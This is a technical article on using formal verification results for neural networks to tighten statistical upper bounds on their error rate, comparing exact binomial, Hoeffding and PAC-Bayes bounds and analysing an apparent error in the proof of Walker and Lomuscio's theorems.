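# Using formal verification of neural networks to inform statistical estimates of their error rate

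## What a test set and a formal proof each establish

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. Engineers can then test the network by running it on inputs not used in training and counting the wrong outputs. They can also verify it formally, using a program that works from the weights to prove that the network meets some requirement on every input in a stated region. Estimates of how often a network will fail have mostly relied on testing alone. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, proposed using proofs to tighten those estimates.

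Before a model that has passed its tests goes into a product, somebody has to estimate how often it will fail in use. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, lists among the main challenges the need for applicants to have adequate confidence that a trained model will perform well on unseen operational data. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, so applicants may become legally required to justify that confidence. A test-set score does not justify it without further argument.

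### Conditions of use, and how often each occurs

"In use" can be defined by the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function, with limits on such things as weather, region, time of day and type of road. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats this definition, which the car industry uses. Aircraft designers have long specified similar limits. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives the example of a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number at which an aircraft type must operate properly.

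These are all sets, so they don't specify how often each input occurs. A flight envelope, for example, doesn't include how many hours an aircraft spends at each altitude. Computing a failure rate requires this kind of information, which comes from the operating distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives inside its operational design domain.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs, using a classifier that tells dogs from cats. It classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where the customer wants to use the system, there are about three dogs for every four cats, and on that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers stayed inside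 the domain and calculated correctly, but the same model has an error rate of 6%, 14% or 9.3% depending on the mix.

Wiesbrock proposes dividing the domain into classes and assigning each a probability. For example, if three sevenths of the inputs are dogs and a third of those dogs are black, then one seventh of the tests should be black dogs. He would keep dividing until the failure rate is roughly uniform within each class, though he concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. Reliability engineers call the set of class probabilities an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates one from usage logs for workflows that combine several language models.

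Safety requirements also depend on the distribution. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases a component's performance requirements on the joint distribution of its inputs and outputs. In this approach, developers must sample their data from the operational design domain.

### True error and test error

Write $D$ for the operating distribution, taken over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct output $y$, and $h$ for the network. A loss function $\ell$ scores each output; for right-or-wrong outputs it is 0 when the network is right and 1 when it is wrong. The true error is the average loss over the operating distribution:

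$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

When each output is either right or wrong, $R$ is the error rate in use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the safety standard IEC 61508 calls this the probability of failure on demand. They add that the lowest achievable rate may be above zero, since if two people label the same image differently, no classifier can agree with both.

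Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so nobody can compute $R$. An engineer can compute the test error, the average loss on $m$ held-out examples drawn from $D$:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

The generalisation gap is the true error minus the error on a sample. On the training set the gap can be large, because training fits the weights to those examples. Walker and Lomuscio note that a network with very many weights can often be set to make almost no errors on any chosen sample, so a perfect training score is weak evidence. On a held-out sample the gap averages zero over repeated draws, but the error on any single draw may be lower or higher than the true error.

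Because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance, statisticians give an upper bound on the true error together with a confidence level, $1-\delta$, which is the probability, over the draw of the sample, that the bound holds. A procedure with 95% confidence gives a false bound for at most one sample in twenty in the long run. This guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, so it no longer holds if a team runs twenty test sets and reports only the best result.

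### What a verifier does

A verifier works with sets of inputs and does not use $D$. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a property as a precondition, which fixes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. The most commonly checked property is local robustness, which requires the output to stay the same, or within a limit, for all inputs near a given one.

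ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, lists three possible results of verification: a proof, a counterexample and an inconclusive result. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it also never returns an inconclusive result. Soundness matters more for estimating an error rate, because an unsound verifier could certify faulty inputs as safe, whereas an incomplete one only leaves some good inputs uncertified.

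The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, and it is easy to do by hand. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes the principle: enclose the values in each layer of the network in a box, using interval arithmetic. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, with weights borrowed from the first layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example:

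$$z_1 = \max(0,\ x_1+x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\ x_1-x_2)$$

The ReLU operation, $\max(0,\cdot)$, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network outputs a score $s = 3.5 - z_1 - z_2$ and answers "clear" when $s$ is positive and "obstacle" otherwise. The property to prove is that the network answers "clear" whenever both inputs lie between $-r$ and $r$.

When $r = 0.5$, the sum $x_1+x_2$ and the difference $x_1-x_2$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$, so after the ReLU, $z_1$ and $z_2$ each lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least $3.5-1-1 = 1.5$. These few steps of arithmetic prove that the score is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in this region.

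The same method works in principle for larger networks. The lower end of a weighted sum is found by taking the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight, then adding the constant term. The result can be trusted because a composition of sound steps is itself sound, as *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) states. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that computing all the bounds takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network.

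When $r = 1$, the sum and the difference lie between $-2$ and $2$, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, and the lower bound on the score is $3.5-2-2=-0.5$. The method therefore fails to prove the property, even though the property is true. Both neurons could reach 2 at once only if $x_1$ were 2, which is outside the box. The interval calculation lets the two neurons vary separately, although they share the same inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the usually very loose interval bounds to this loss of dependencies, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the intervals tend to widen as the number of layers grows.

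At $r = 2$ the property is false. The input $(2, 0)$ gives $z_1 = z_2 = 2$ and a score of $-0.5$, so the network outputs "obstacle". Interval propagation alone would not find this counterexample. It returns a lower bound of $-4.5$, so the result is again "undecided".

Linear relaxations do better by carrying formulas through the network in place of bare numbers. When the input $a$ of a ReLU lies between $-2$ and $2$, its output is at most $0.5a+1$. For $r=1$ this gives

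$$z_1+z_2 \le 0.5(x_1+x_2)+1+0.5(x_1-x_2)+1 = x_1+2 \le 3$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, so the score is at least 0.5. This proves the property that plain intervals could not prove. The lower bounds on the score compare as follows.

| Box | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | Actual minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0.5$ | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $r=1$ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $r=2$ | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

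Exact solvers aim for the result in the last column. As Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain, they encode each ReLU without approximation, for instance with a binary variable for whether it is active, and search for an input that violates the property. If no such input exists, the property holds. These methods are sound and complete, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially. Branch and bound splits a hard problem into easier pieces and applies a quickly computed bound to each. If we split the box with $r=1$ at $x_2=0$, plain intervals give a score of at least 0.5 on each half, which proves the property for the whole box.

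Size places a hard limit on formal verification. Bensalem and colleagues observe that methods for checking local robustness can handle either only a limited number of neurons or only a limited number of input dimensions varying at once.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Testing samples a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. By ISO/IEC's count, there are at most $256^{3n}$ colour images with $n$ pixels at the usual 8 bits per channel. For a thumbnail of ten pixels by ten, that number has 723 digits. A thousand tests show how the network handles a thousand of those images but establish nothing with certainty about the rest.

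A network can pass every test and still have a non-negligible error rate. One that fails on one input in a thousand will pass 1,000 independent tests about 37% of the time. But if the tester samples inputs properly, errors should appear in the test set about as often as they do in operation. An error that affects 5% of operating inputs will almost surely appear in a sample of 1,000, even if nobody anticipated it.

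A proof has no such connection to use, so it does not show how often inputs fall in the region it covers. If the inputs to the small network above are spread evenly over the square from $-2$ to $2$, the box with $r = 0.5$ contains one sixteenth of them, or about 6%. If the two inputs are instead independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25, the same box contains about 91% of them. The network and the proof are the same in both cases, so further analysis of the weights would not reveal which distribution the inputs follow.

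According to ISO/IEC, a local robustness guarantee is also limited to the area around the sample that the verifier started from and does not extend to the other samples in the dataset. Proofs around a thousand test images therefore cover only the neighbourhoods of those images, and how many future images will fall within them depends on the operating distribution.

Wiesbrock concludes from considerations like these that only statistical analysis can determine functional quality. He counts formal verification among the methods that are fruitful but don't account for the statistical nature of AI systems. He is right that a proof alone doesn't give an error rate, but it can help a statistician estimate one. Knowing for certain how the network behaves on part of its inputs leaves less to estimate.

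### Putting the two together

A verified region is a set of inputs for all of which a sound verifier has proved the stated property. It may be a single box or a union of many boxes. Its mass, $p$, is the probability that an input from the operating distribution falls inside it. The outside error, $R_{\text{out}}$, is the model's error rate on inputs that fall outside it.

If a proof shows that the network makes no errors inside the verified region, all its errors come from the remaining share $1-p$ of the inputs, and the true error is $R = (1-p)\,R_{\text{out}}$. Tests are then needed only to estimate $R_{\text{out}}$, the error rate outside the region.

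One example is enough to compare the ways of using a proof: 1,000 held-out tests, 95% confidence, and a verified region with probability mass 0.5 or 0.9. About 500 of the tests should fall outside the region if its mass is 0.5, and about 100 if it is 0.9. Without any tests, the proof would cap the true error at 50% or 10%, because at worst the network fails on every input outside the region. Either cap is too high for almost any safety-critical product, so showing that the error is low enough still depends mostly on the tests.

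Walker and Lomuscio turned the idea into theorems about PAC bounds (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct"), which are upper limits on the true error that hold at a stated confidence level. The argument needs these premises:

- The network is fixed before anyone draws the test sample, and its weights do not depend on that sample.
- The tests are independent draws from the operating distribution.
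- The choice of the verified region does not depend on the test sample either.
- The loss is zero everywhere in the region. The proved property must therefore guarantee a correct output, which is more than an unchanging one.
- The mass $p$ is known. Walker and Lomuscio assume this in their theorems and suggest that in practice one would estimate $p$ from a separate sample, with a confidence interval.

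## How tightly test data alone bound the error rate

A proof is worth adding to a set of tests only if the two together give a smaller upper limit on the error rate than the tests alone. When each output is either right or wrong, the limit to compare against is the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) urges machine-learning researchers to report it as standard practice.

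### The exact binomial bound

Testing a fixed network on a random input is like tossing a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $R$. If the $m$ tests are independent, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is

$$\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,R)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}R^{j}(1-R)^{m-j}$$

The chance of seeing so few errors in the sample shrinks as the true error rate $R$ grows. The exact upper bound is the largest $R$ at which this chance is at least $\delta$. The true error rate can exceed the bound only if the sample contained so few errors that the chance of such a result was below $\delta$, so the bound holds with confidence at least $1-\delta$. Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight".

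With no errors, the sum has a single term, $(1-R)^m$. Setting it equal to $\delta$ gives

$$R \le 1-\delta^{1/m}$$

For 1,000 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.0030, or three errors per thousand inputs. For $m$ tests, the bound is approximately $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, which is about $3/m$ at 95% confidence.

### Hoeffding's bound

Walker and Lomuscio start from a different result, Hoeffding's inequality. It requires only that each loss lies in a fixed range, so it also covers graded losses, such as how far a predicted runway corner lies from the real one. For losses between 0 and 1, the derivation takes a few lines. Choose any $t>0$. The test error falls short of the true error by $s$ or more exactly when

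$$\exp\Big(t\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R-\ell_i)\Big)\ \ge\ \exp(tms)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on test $i$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a value $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Because the tests are independent, the mean of the left-hand side is a product of $m$ equal factors, and a lemma of Hoeffding's limits each factor to $\exp(t^2/8)$. Therefore

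$$\Pr(R-\hat R\ge s)\ \le\ \exp\big(-tms+mt^2/8\big)$$

The choice $t=4s$ makes the right-hand side smallest, at $\exp(-2ms^2)$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$R\ \le\ \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.0387 to the observed error rate, about thirteen times the exact bound for a run without failures. Hoeffding's lemma must hold even for the most variable loss possible, that of a network that is wrong half the time. The loss of a network that is rarely wrong varies far less, and the exact bound is tighter because it reflects this.

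| Errors in 1,000 tests | Exact bound, 95% | Hoeffding's bound, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.87% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 3.97% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 4.87% |
| 50 | 6.29% | 8.87% |

Hoeffding's bound and the exact calculation come closer together as the error rate approaches one half. Langford's example is a forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places its true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation places it between 30% and 47%. Safety-critical networks have error rates near zero, where the choice of bound matters most. A hybrid method that combines proof with test data may therefore improve on Hoeffding's bound and still be less tight than an exact calculation from test data alone.

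Langford also warns against the popular shortcut of taking the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If a test run has no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width, even after only ten tests.

### How many tests without a failure

Solving $(1-R)^m\le\delta$ for $m$ gives the number of failure-free tests needed to show that the error rate is no higher than $R$.

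| Error rate to show | Exact, 95% | Exact, 99% | Hoeffding, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1.5 trillion |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

At one test per second, running the tests that the exact bound requires at 95% confidence takes 50 minutes for the first row, 35 days for the second and 95 years for the third. Raising the confidence to 99% requires about 50% more tests, so the testing time depends mainly on the error rate.

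The failure rates required in aviation span the range in this table. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative hazard analysis for an autonomous aircraft. It allows one failure in 10,000 approaches for detecting the runway, one in ten million for an erroneous latitude and one in a billion for an erroneous pitch angle. Even the runway detection rate would take 29,956 approaches without a failure to demonstrate by testing alone. When that many can't be run, one way to use other evidence is conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with partial prior beliefs about the failure rate.

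A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest tests, but it can reject a network that meets the requirement. A network with a true error rate of one in 2,000, half the rate the first row allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. Suppose that, if exactly one test fails, the team continues to a total of 4,742 tests and passes the network if there are no more failures, because one failure in 4,742 satisfies the exact bound. A network with an error rate of one in 1,000 then has a 7.6% chance of passing, above the intended 5%. The team must therefore set the stopping rule before testing begins and calculate the confidence level for the whole plan.

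### Bounds calculated on the training set

Developers can't train on the data they hold back for testing. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) puts the share typically held back at 10 to 35%. A bound calculated on the training set would free that data for training, but the bounds above don't apply there, because training picks the weights for their low error on those same examples.

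One solution is to prove a bound for all weight settings at once. Suppose there are $M$ possible settings, and allow each a chance of only $\delta/M$ that the sample is misleading about it. The chance that the sample is misleading about any of them is then at most $\delta$. So with confidence $1-\delta$, every setting satisfies

$$R\ \le\ \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}$$

including the one that training selects, where $\hat R$ is now the training error. This is the classical PAC bound that Walker and Lomuscio quote.

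For large networks this bound is vacuous, meaning that it permits every possible error rate. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $M=2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples the slack is 13.6, and the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1,360%. Reducing the slack to 0.0387 would take 7.4 billion examples.

With a held-out sample, the bound has to cover only one setting, so $M=1$ and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's bound, which does not depend on the size of the network. Walker and Lomuscio use a held-out sample for simplicity.

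PAC-Bayes bounds keep the training data but replace the count of settings with a bet. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution $P$ over networks, the prior. Training then produces another distribution $Q$, the posterior, and the bound covers the average error of a network drawn at random from $Q$. A version due to Catoni, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues analyse, is

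$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\lambda\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\frac{1}{8m\lambda}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$, and $\lambda$ is a positive number fixed in advance. The penalty is small if the prior already gave high probability to networks like the trained one, however many weights they have.

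Picard-Weibel and colleagues work through a case with two classifiers and 500 examples. One classifier makes no errors on the examples, the other is wrong on half of them, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. With $\lambda=0.01$ and 95% confidence, the penalty terms are about 0.007, 0.030 and 0.025, which add up to a bound of 6.2%. If somebody had picked the better classifier beforehand and tested it on those 500 examples, the exact bound would be 0.6%.

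The difficulty for real networks is choosing a prior, before seeing the data, that gives enough probability to accurate ones. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that for Catoni's bound to guarantee a 1.5% error rate from 60,000 examples ($\delta=0.035$), the prior must give a probability of more than $5.3\times10^{-12}$ to networks with a training error below 1.65%. Even that small a probability is hard to reach. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a model that guesses every digit at random has a probability below $10^{-50000}$ of doing that well.

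Researchers therefore usually train the prior on part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest, which amounts to holding out a test set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the results of two 2021 papers with plain test-set bounds, and the test-set bound was tighter in 13 of 14 cases. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

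Non-vacuous bounds now exist for language models with billions of parameters, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out. The paper also disputes the common belief that PAC-Bayes reasoning applies only to randomised networks. Non-vacuous bounds can still be loose, however. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which counts the internal features a model uses instead of its weights, reports a bound of 14.84 bits of prediction loss for the small version of GPT-2. The measured loss is 7.37 bits, and random guessing gives 15.62.

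*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reduces the problem by keeping the weights fixed and bounding the error only over the choice of prompt. There are still so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can give a vacuous bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt and 100 examples, a bound that holds for all prompts at once adds 105 percentage points to the measured error rate. Stability bounds instead rely on how little a trained network changes when one training example changes. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) applies the exact binomial bound to the rate at which two models disagree.

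The exact test-set bound is still the better choice for an engineer who has a finished network and can obtain fresh labelled data. Training-set bounds are more useful for studying why networks generalise, or when there are too few data to hold any back for testing.

### What the test set has to satisfy

The exact bound holds for any network architecture, but it relies on the strong assumption that the tests are drawn independently from the distribution. Langford calls this the only assumption that nobody can verify, and notes that for weather data it holds only approximately, and only when the days are far apart.

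Durand and colleagues have 3,488 real test images from nine flights. If the images were independent and the network made no errors on them, the exact upper bound on its error rate would be 0.086%. But images from the same flight share a camera and much of the weather and scenery. Counting each flight as a single test would raise the bound to 28%. The effective number of tests is somewhere between nine and 3,488, but it can't be determined from the images alone. Durand and colleagues base their failure estimate on simulated cases sampled from the operational domain instead.

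The draws must also come from the operating distribution. A random split of an old dataset gives a valid bound for the conditions in which that dataset was collected. If the system will operate in different conditions, the bound may be badly wrong, and adding more images from the same source won't correct it.

The network has to be final before the test, so even changes that look purely technical have to be made by then. Durand and colleagues point out that converting a model to run on an aircraft's computer can round its weights and alter its performance, so they calculate the certification results on the converted version.

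Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee, and how much depends on what the developers learn from it. Suppose a team prepares 20 networks in advance, tests them all on the same 1,000 inputs and picks one that makes no errors. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 accounts for the choice and raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.60%.

The bound is worse if the team builds each network after seeing the previous result. With 20 rounds of pass or fail, the sequence of results could lead to any of about a million networks, and a bound that covers all of them is 1.7% for a network that makes no errors on the test. If the team sees the exact number of errors each time, the same calculation gives 12.6%. These are worst-case bounds, and the network's real error rate may be far lower, but the test no longer shows that it is.

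Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep the certification set and never show its images to developers. If the network fails, the certification team may describe the general kind of situation that caused trouble, but it does not hand over the failed examples for retraining. This limits what developers learn about the certification set, but even a general description reveals something about it. Using a fresh sample for the final test avoids this problem where a team can collect one.

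### Modelling the domain and deciding when to stop

A tester who cannot sample the operating distribution directly can try to model it. Wiesbrock's proposal of September 2026 does this with an ontology extended with probabilities. An ontology is a formal inventory of what can occur in a domain, with the properties and relations of each thing. Wiesbrock's railway example includes weather, signals, stations, crossing roads and a track of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Each combination of properties, or abstract test case, is a class to which he assigns a probability.

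There are too many of those probabilities to list by hand, so the modeller instead enters how common each value of a property is overall, for example that 10% of lines are urban, and describes dependencies with simple functions, for example that faster lines tend to have straighter track. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both and represents it as a Bayesian network, a graph of which properties depend on which. Sampling from it gives an abstract case such as "high-speed line, long section, almost straight". A further step picks exact values within those categories, and a simulator can turn the result into an image for the system under test.

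The model also allows the tester to fix in advance when testing may stop. One of Wiesbrock's two rules asks for

$$n\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{d}\Big)^2\hat p$$

tests, where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate, $d$ is the permitted deviation and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution (1.96 for 95% confidence). The system passes if $\hat p$ is below the permitted rate $p_0$ by more than $d$. This has the same defect as Langford's two-standard-deviation shortcut: with no failures, $\hat p=0$ and the formula asks for no tests at all. The exact binomial bound should replace it in that case.

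The other rule avoids this by planning for a system whose true failure rate is expected to be $p=p_0/2$:

$$n\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{\sigma_p\,z_{1-\alpha}+\sigma_{p_0}\,z_{1-\beta}}{p_0-p}\Big)^2$$

Here $\sigma_q=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at failure rate $q$, $\alpha$ is the risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and $\beta$ is the risk of accepting one that fails at rate $p_0$. The safety guarantee therefore depends on $\beta$, although $\alpha$ is called the "significance level". For $p_0$ of one in a thousand and both risks at 5%, the rule requires about 31,500 tests. This is about ten times as many as the failure-free rule requires, but a system with half the permitted failure rate now passes 95% of the time instead of 22%.

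An average error rate can meet a requirement even when the rate for one group does not. Wiesbrock describes a detector that misses people with light skin at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and people with dark skin at $2\times10^{-8}$. With equal numbers of each, the average is about $10^{-8}$, which meets the requirement. He would apply the requirement to each group separately, using the distribution of conditions within that group. Showing that a group meets it with 95% confidence takes about 300 million failure-free tests.

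Tests that contain classes in the wrong proportions can still be used after reweighting, but the estimate is less precise. In Wiesbrock's dog and cat example, the tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs can weight the two results by the real ratio. The estimate is then correct on average, but it depends so heavily on the 100 dogs that it is only about as precise as one from 335 tests in the right proportions. Reweighting can't correct for a class that the tests left out.

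The larger weakness is that the confidence level accounts only for chance in the sampling and assumes the ontology's probabilities are correct. Suppose the ontology omits fallen trees, which lie on the track in one scene out of 100,000, and the detector misses all of them. The true error rate is then at least one in 100,000, yet the detector could pass any number of tests sampled from the ontology. To support a claim of one error in a million, the ontology would need to be about that accurate, and Wiesbrock's example is much coarser, with cars that don't slow down as they approach a crossing.

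He replies that any approximation of the real population is better than none, and he reports experiments in which even rough statistical models did better than choosing combinations of properties without regard to frequency. This is a good reason to use such a model for selecting tests, but a weaker reason to trust a very small failure rate calculated from it. The AI-LOK research project has tried the approach in an exploratory way for railway object detection, but it has not yet been tried in depth on a concrete AI system.

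## Conditioning a statistical bound on a verified region

Hoeffding's bound adds a fixed margin to the test error. Walker and Lomuscio use the verified region to shrink that margin. Their Theorem 2 lowers the bound at the same confidence level, and their Theorem 3 raises the confidence level for the same bound. The gains are modest, and both proofs contain mistakes. Despite the mistake, the bounds from Theorem 2 still hold at 95% confidence for outputs scored as right or wrong, but they can be wrong at much higher confidence levels. Theorem 3 can be badly wrong even at 95%.

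### The two theorems

Both theorems assume the five premises listed earlier, including that the mass $p$ is known and that the loss is zero throughout the region. The loss can be graded, but it must lie between 0 and some maximum $C$, which is 1 for right-or-wrong outputs.

According to Theorem 2, the following holds with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$R\ \le\ \hat R+C\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac{(1-p)+\sqrt{(1-p)^2+4p\,\delta^{1/m}}}{2\,\delta^{1/m}}}$$

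Theorem 3 concerns the ordinary Hoeffding bound, $R\le\hat R+C\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. It states that this bound holds with probability at least

$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,\delta_k\,p^{m-k}(1-p)^k$$

where

$$\delta_k=\exp\left(-2m\left(\frac{m-k}{Ck}\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of tests that fall outside the region. With $p=0$, both theorems reduce to Hoeffding's bound.

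Walker and Lomuscio write both statements as probabilities conditional on zero loss in the region. For a fixed network, the loss there either is zero or isn't, so the condition is an extra premise rather than a random event. Hoeffding's bound already holds for every network, including those with a verified region. A proof can therefore reduce the bound's slack only by ruling out some of the networks that make so much slack necessary.

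### Deriving Theorem 2

The argument begins like the derivation of Hoeffding's bound, which Walker and Lomuscio take from Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. For any $t>0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(R-\hat R>s)\ \le\ e^{-tms}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(t\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R-\ell_i)\Big)\Big]$$

The expectation on the right is a moment generating function, which grows with the spread of the sum. In the ordinary derivation, each test contributes a factor of at most $\exp(t^2C^2/8)$.

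Walker and Lomuscio sort the possible samples by $k$. The chance that exactly $k$ tests fall outside the region is $\binom{m}{k}p^{m-k}(1-p)^k$. They treat the other $m-k$ tests as contributing nothing to the sum, because the loss is zero there, so only $k$ factors remain. Averaging over $k$ and applying the binomial theorem gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}p^{m-k}(1-p)^k\,e^{kt^2C^2/8}=\Big(p+(1-p)\,e^{t^2C^2/8}\Big)^m$$

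They then choose $t=4s/C^2$, which turns the limit on the failure probability into

$$e^{-4ms^2/C^2}\Big(p+(1-p)\,e^{2s^2/C^2}\Big)^m$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives a quadratic equation in $\exp(2s^2/C^2)$. Its positive root gives the slack in Theorem 2.

### The size of the gain

The formula becomes much simpler for large samples. The slack $s$ is then small, so the bracket is close to $\exp(2(1-p)s^2/C^2)$, and the limit on the failure probability is close to $\exp(-2(1+p)ms^2/C^2)$. Solving for $s$ gives

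$$s\ \approx\ C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m(1+p)}}$$

This is Hoeffding's slack for $m(1+p)$ tests, so under Theorem 2, verifying a tenth of the probability mass reduces the slack as much as running a tenth more tests. For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence with $C=1$, the full formula gives these values.

| Mass of the region | Slack | Reduction | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0387 | none | 1,000 |
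| 0.1 | 0.0369 | 5% | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0316 | 18% | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.0281 | 27% | 1,900 |
| 1 | 0.0274 | 29% | 2,000 |

Walker and Lomuscio say in their abstract that the bound tightens in proportion to the mass of the verified region. This is roughly true for small regions, where the reduction is about half the mass, but the reduction can never exceed 29%.

The slack in the last row should be zero, because a region with mass 1 leaves no room for errors. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge the discrepancy and accept it in exchange for an explicit formula. The slack remains because they keep the value of $t$ that is best for the ordinary bound, although a larger $t$ would give a smaller result once part of the mass drops out of the sum.

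For right-or-wrong outputs, the gain from verification has no practical use, because the exact binomial bound is tighter even without it. If 1,000 tests produce no errors, Theorem 2 gives an upper limit of 3.16% at a verified mass of 0.5 and 2.81% at 0.9, while the exact bound is 0.30%. The exact bound is tighter for any number of errors, because at this sample size and confidence level it exceeds the observed error rate by at most about 0.0265, while Theorem 2 adds at least 0.0274. Theorem 2 could be useful only for graded losses, which the binomial calculation doesn't cover.

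### A mistake in the proof

Walker and Lomuscio posted the paper in July 2024 and have not revised it. Walker's list of *Publications* includes it only as a preprint, and no correction has appeared. The check below seems to be new, but it is short enough to repeat in a spreadsheet.

The mistake is in the step that drops the tests inside the region. Each term of the sum is $R-\ell_i$, which equals $R$ inside the region because the loss $\ell_i$ is zero there. Each of these tests should therefore contribute a factor of $e^{tR}$, but the proof uses a factor of 1.

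The tests outside the region also get the wrong factor. Hoeffding's lemma applies to a quantity with mean zero. Scott and Zimmer (2014) state this condition explicitly in *Hoeffding's Inequality*, the lecture notes that Walker and Lomuscio cite for the lemma. The average loss outside the region is $R/(1-p)$, which is larger than $R$, so $R-\ell_i$ has a negative mean there.

These two mistakes cancel in the average of the sum but not in its spread. The number of tests that land in the region is random, which makes the test error vary from one sample to the next. The proof omits this variation and includes only the variation among the tests outside the region.

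An extreme case isolates the missing part. Take a region with mass 0.5 and a network that is wrong on every input outside it. The true error is then 0.5. Every test outside has a loss of exactly 1, so all the variation in the test error comes from how many tests land outside. Each term of the sum is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability, and the correct factor per test is

$$\tfrac12 e^{t/2}+\tfrac12 e^{-t/2}\ \approx\ 1+\tfrac{t^2}{8}$$

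The proof replaces it with

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12 e^{t^2/8}\ \approx\ 1+\tfrac{t^2}{16}$$

which accounts for only half of the spread.

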